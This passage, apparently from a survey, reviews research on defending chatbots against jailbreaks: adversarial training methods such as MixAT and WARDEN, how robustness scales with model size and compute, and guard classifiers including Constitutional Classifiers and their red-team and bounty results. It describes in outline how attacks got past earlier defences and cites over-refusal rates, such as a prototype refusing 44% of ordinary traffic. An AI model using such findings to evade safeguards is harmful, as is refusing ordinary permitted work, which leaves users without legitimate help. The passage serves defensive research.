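MixAT's low failure rate did not hold against a kind of attack outside its training and original tests. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) found that one such attack broke every earlier defence it tested, including MixAT. When the attacker could use the best of several attacks, the paper's own method failed on 18% of requests, compared with 75% to 93% for other adversarially trained models. The method uses a diffusion model to produce training prompts that better represent the range of real prompts, and it adds embedding shifts. The researchers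 suspect that MixAT's training depends too much on the weaknesses of one model.

By contrast, training on one kind of attack was enough in the tests of *AttentionSwitch*. When trained only on human-written jailbreaks, it rejected 98.32% of attacks, slightly more than when trained on three kinds. It also refused about 11% of the requests in a test for excessive refusals. How well protection carries over to other attacks depends on which attacks the tests include.

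Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changed the weights of the examples instead of the examples themselves. CAT and MixAT average the losses, so a few very successful attacks may have little influence. The new method, WARDEN, gives each example a weight proportional to

exp(L/τ)

where L is its loss and τ controls how strongly training favours the hardest examples. If three losses are 1, 1 and 4, the last example gets 91% of the weight when τ is 1 and 40% when τ is 10. A very large τ gives each a third. WARDEN can therefore move between the average and worst-case training that Tramèr and Boneh compared for images.

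On Mistral 7B, another open chatbot, WARDEN reduced CAPO's average failure rate from 44.1% to 20.6%. It also reduced MixAT's average on Zephyr-7B from 1.25% to zero, but that is a difference of only two successes in 160 attempts (four attacks on each of 40 requests). One version of CAT with WARDEN resisted every attack on Llama 3 8B but answered only 65% of simple harmless requests.

Embedding shifts remain popular because attacking text takes much more compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) gives this as the reason for using them.

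### Model size and computing power

Larger models are not always harder to fool. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* tested classifiers built on two families of language models, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. On film reviews, a suffix attack fooled the smallest model in the Pythia family almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, one Pythia model was more vulnerable than another one-fiftieth its size. *HarmBench* found no link between size and robustness within families of chatbots with 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also found that size did not predict robustness across seven models, and that the models' ranking depended on how the researchers judged success.

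Model size matters more once adversarial training begins. Larger classifiers needed fewer adversarial examples to become equally robust, but they used more computation overall because each example took more to generate and train on. They were also more robust when the attack changed. After training on strings added at the end of a text, large models kept most of their protection when the string appeared 90% of the way through, while small models improved slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the string was moved to the beginning.

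The study also compared how much computation each side needs. Suppose an attacker needs computing power A to succeed 2% of the time against a model whose adversarial training used D:

A = cDˢ

Here c and s are constants for a given model size. The study found that s was below 1 at every size, so doubling the defender's computation less than doubled the attacker's. With s = 0.5, for example, a defender would have to use four times as much computation to double the attacker's. Larger models shifted the balance towards the defender, and the researchers expect that defence could eventually take less computation than attack if the trend continues.

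That projection applies to classifiers trained on suffix attacks, not to chatbots. The researchers note that training on shifted representations, which takes less compute, could improve the defender's position. An attack that differs from those used in training worsens that position.

### Guard classifiers

A developer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and put a classifier in front of it. Each training example then has a fixed label again, because the classifier only has to decide whether a text is harmful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe such a system at the AI company Anthropic. They turned to classifiers partly because training a chatbot on successful attacks had not generalized reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code.

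They build the training data in several steps:

1. Write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.
2. Have a language model generate harmful and harmless requests and answers for each item.
3. Alter these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known kinds of jailbreak, alone or in combination.
4. Add new attacks generated by a language model, along with a large pool of ordinary harmless texts.

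One classifier then checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the chatbot writes it.

Sharma and colleagues tested protection against unfamiliar attacks with 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used alterations absent from the training data. The chatbot alone failed on 86% of them, and the guarded chatbot on less than 5%. In an experiment with only a quarter of the training data, using more kinds of alteration in training generally improved detection. This supports covering many attack families rather than adding more examples of a few.

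The test was limited because it used only ten underlying requests and a prepared set of attempts, and because the researchers chose the classifiers' thresholds using their jailbreak dataset. The system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot.

People also attacked an earlier prototype for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that got detailed answers to all ten target questions. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result does not show that the later, more practical system was equally robust.

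*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that two new kinds of attack got past the earlier design, which checked prompts and answers separately. Its "exchange classifier" reads each answer together with its prompt. To save computation, the final system first runs a probe, a very small classifier that reuses the hidden representations the chatbot has already computed. The probe sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier. In the table comparing the systems, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight harmful questions.

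| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newer design clearly saves computation, using about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none.

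No one found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with a small and a large classifier, using automated tools and considerable effort.
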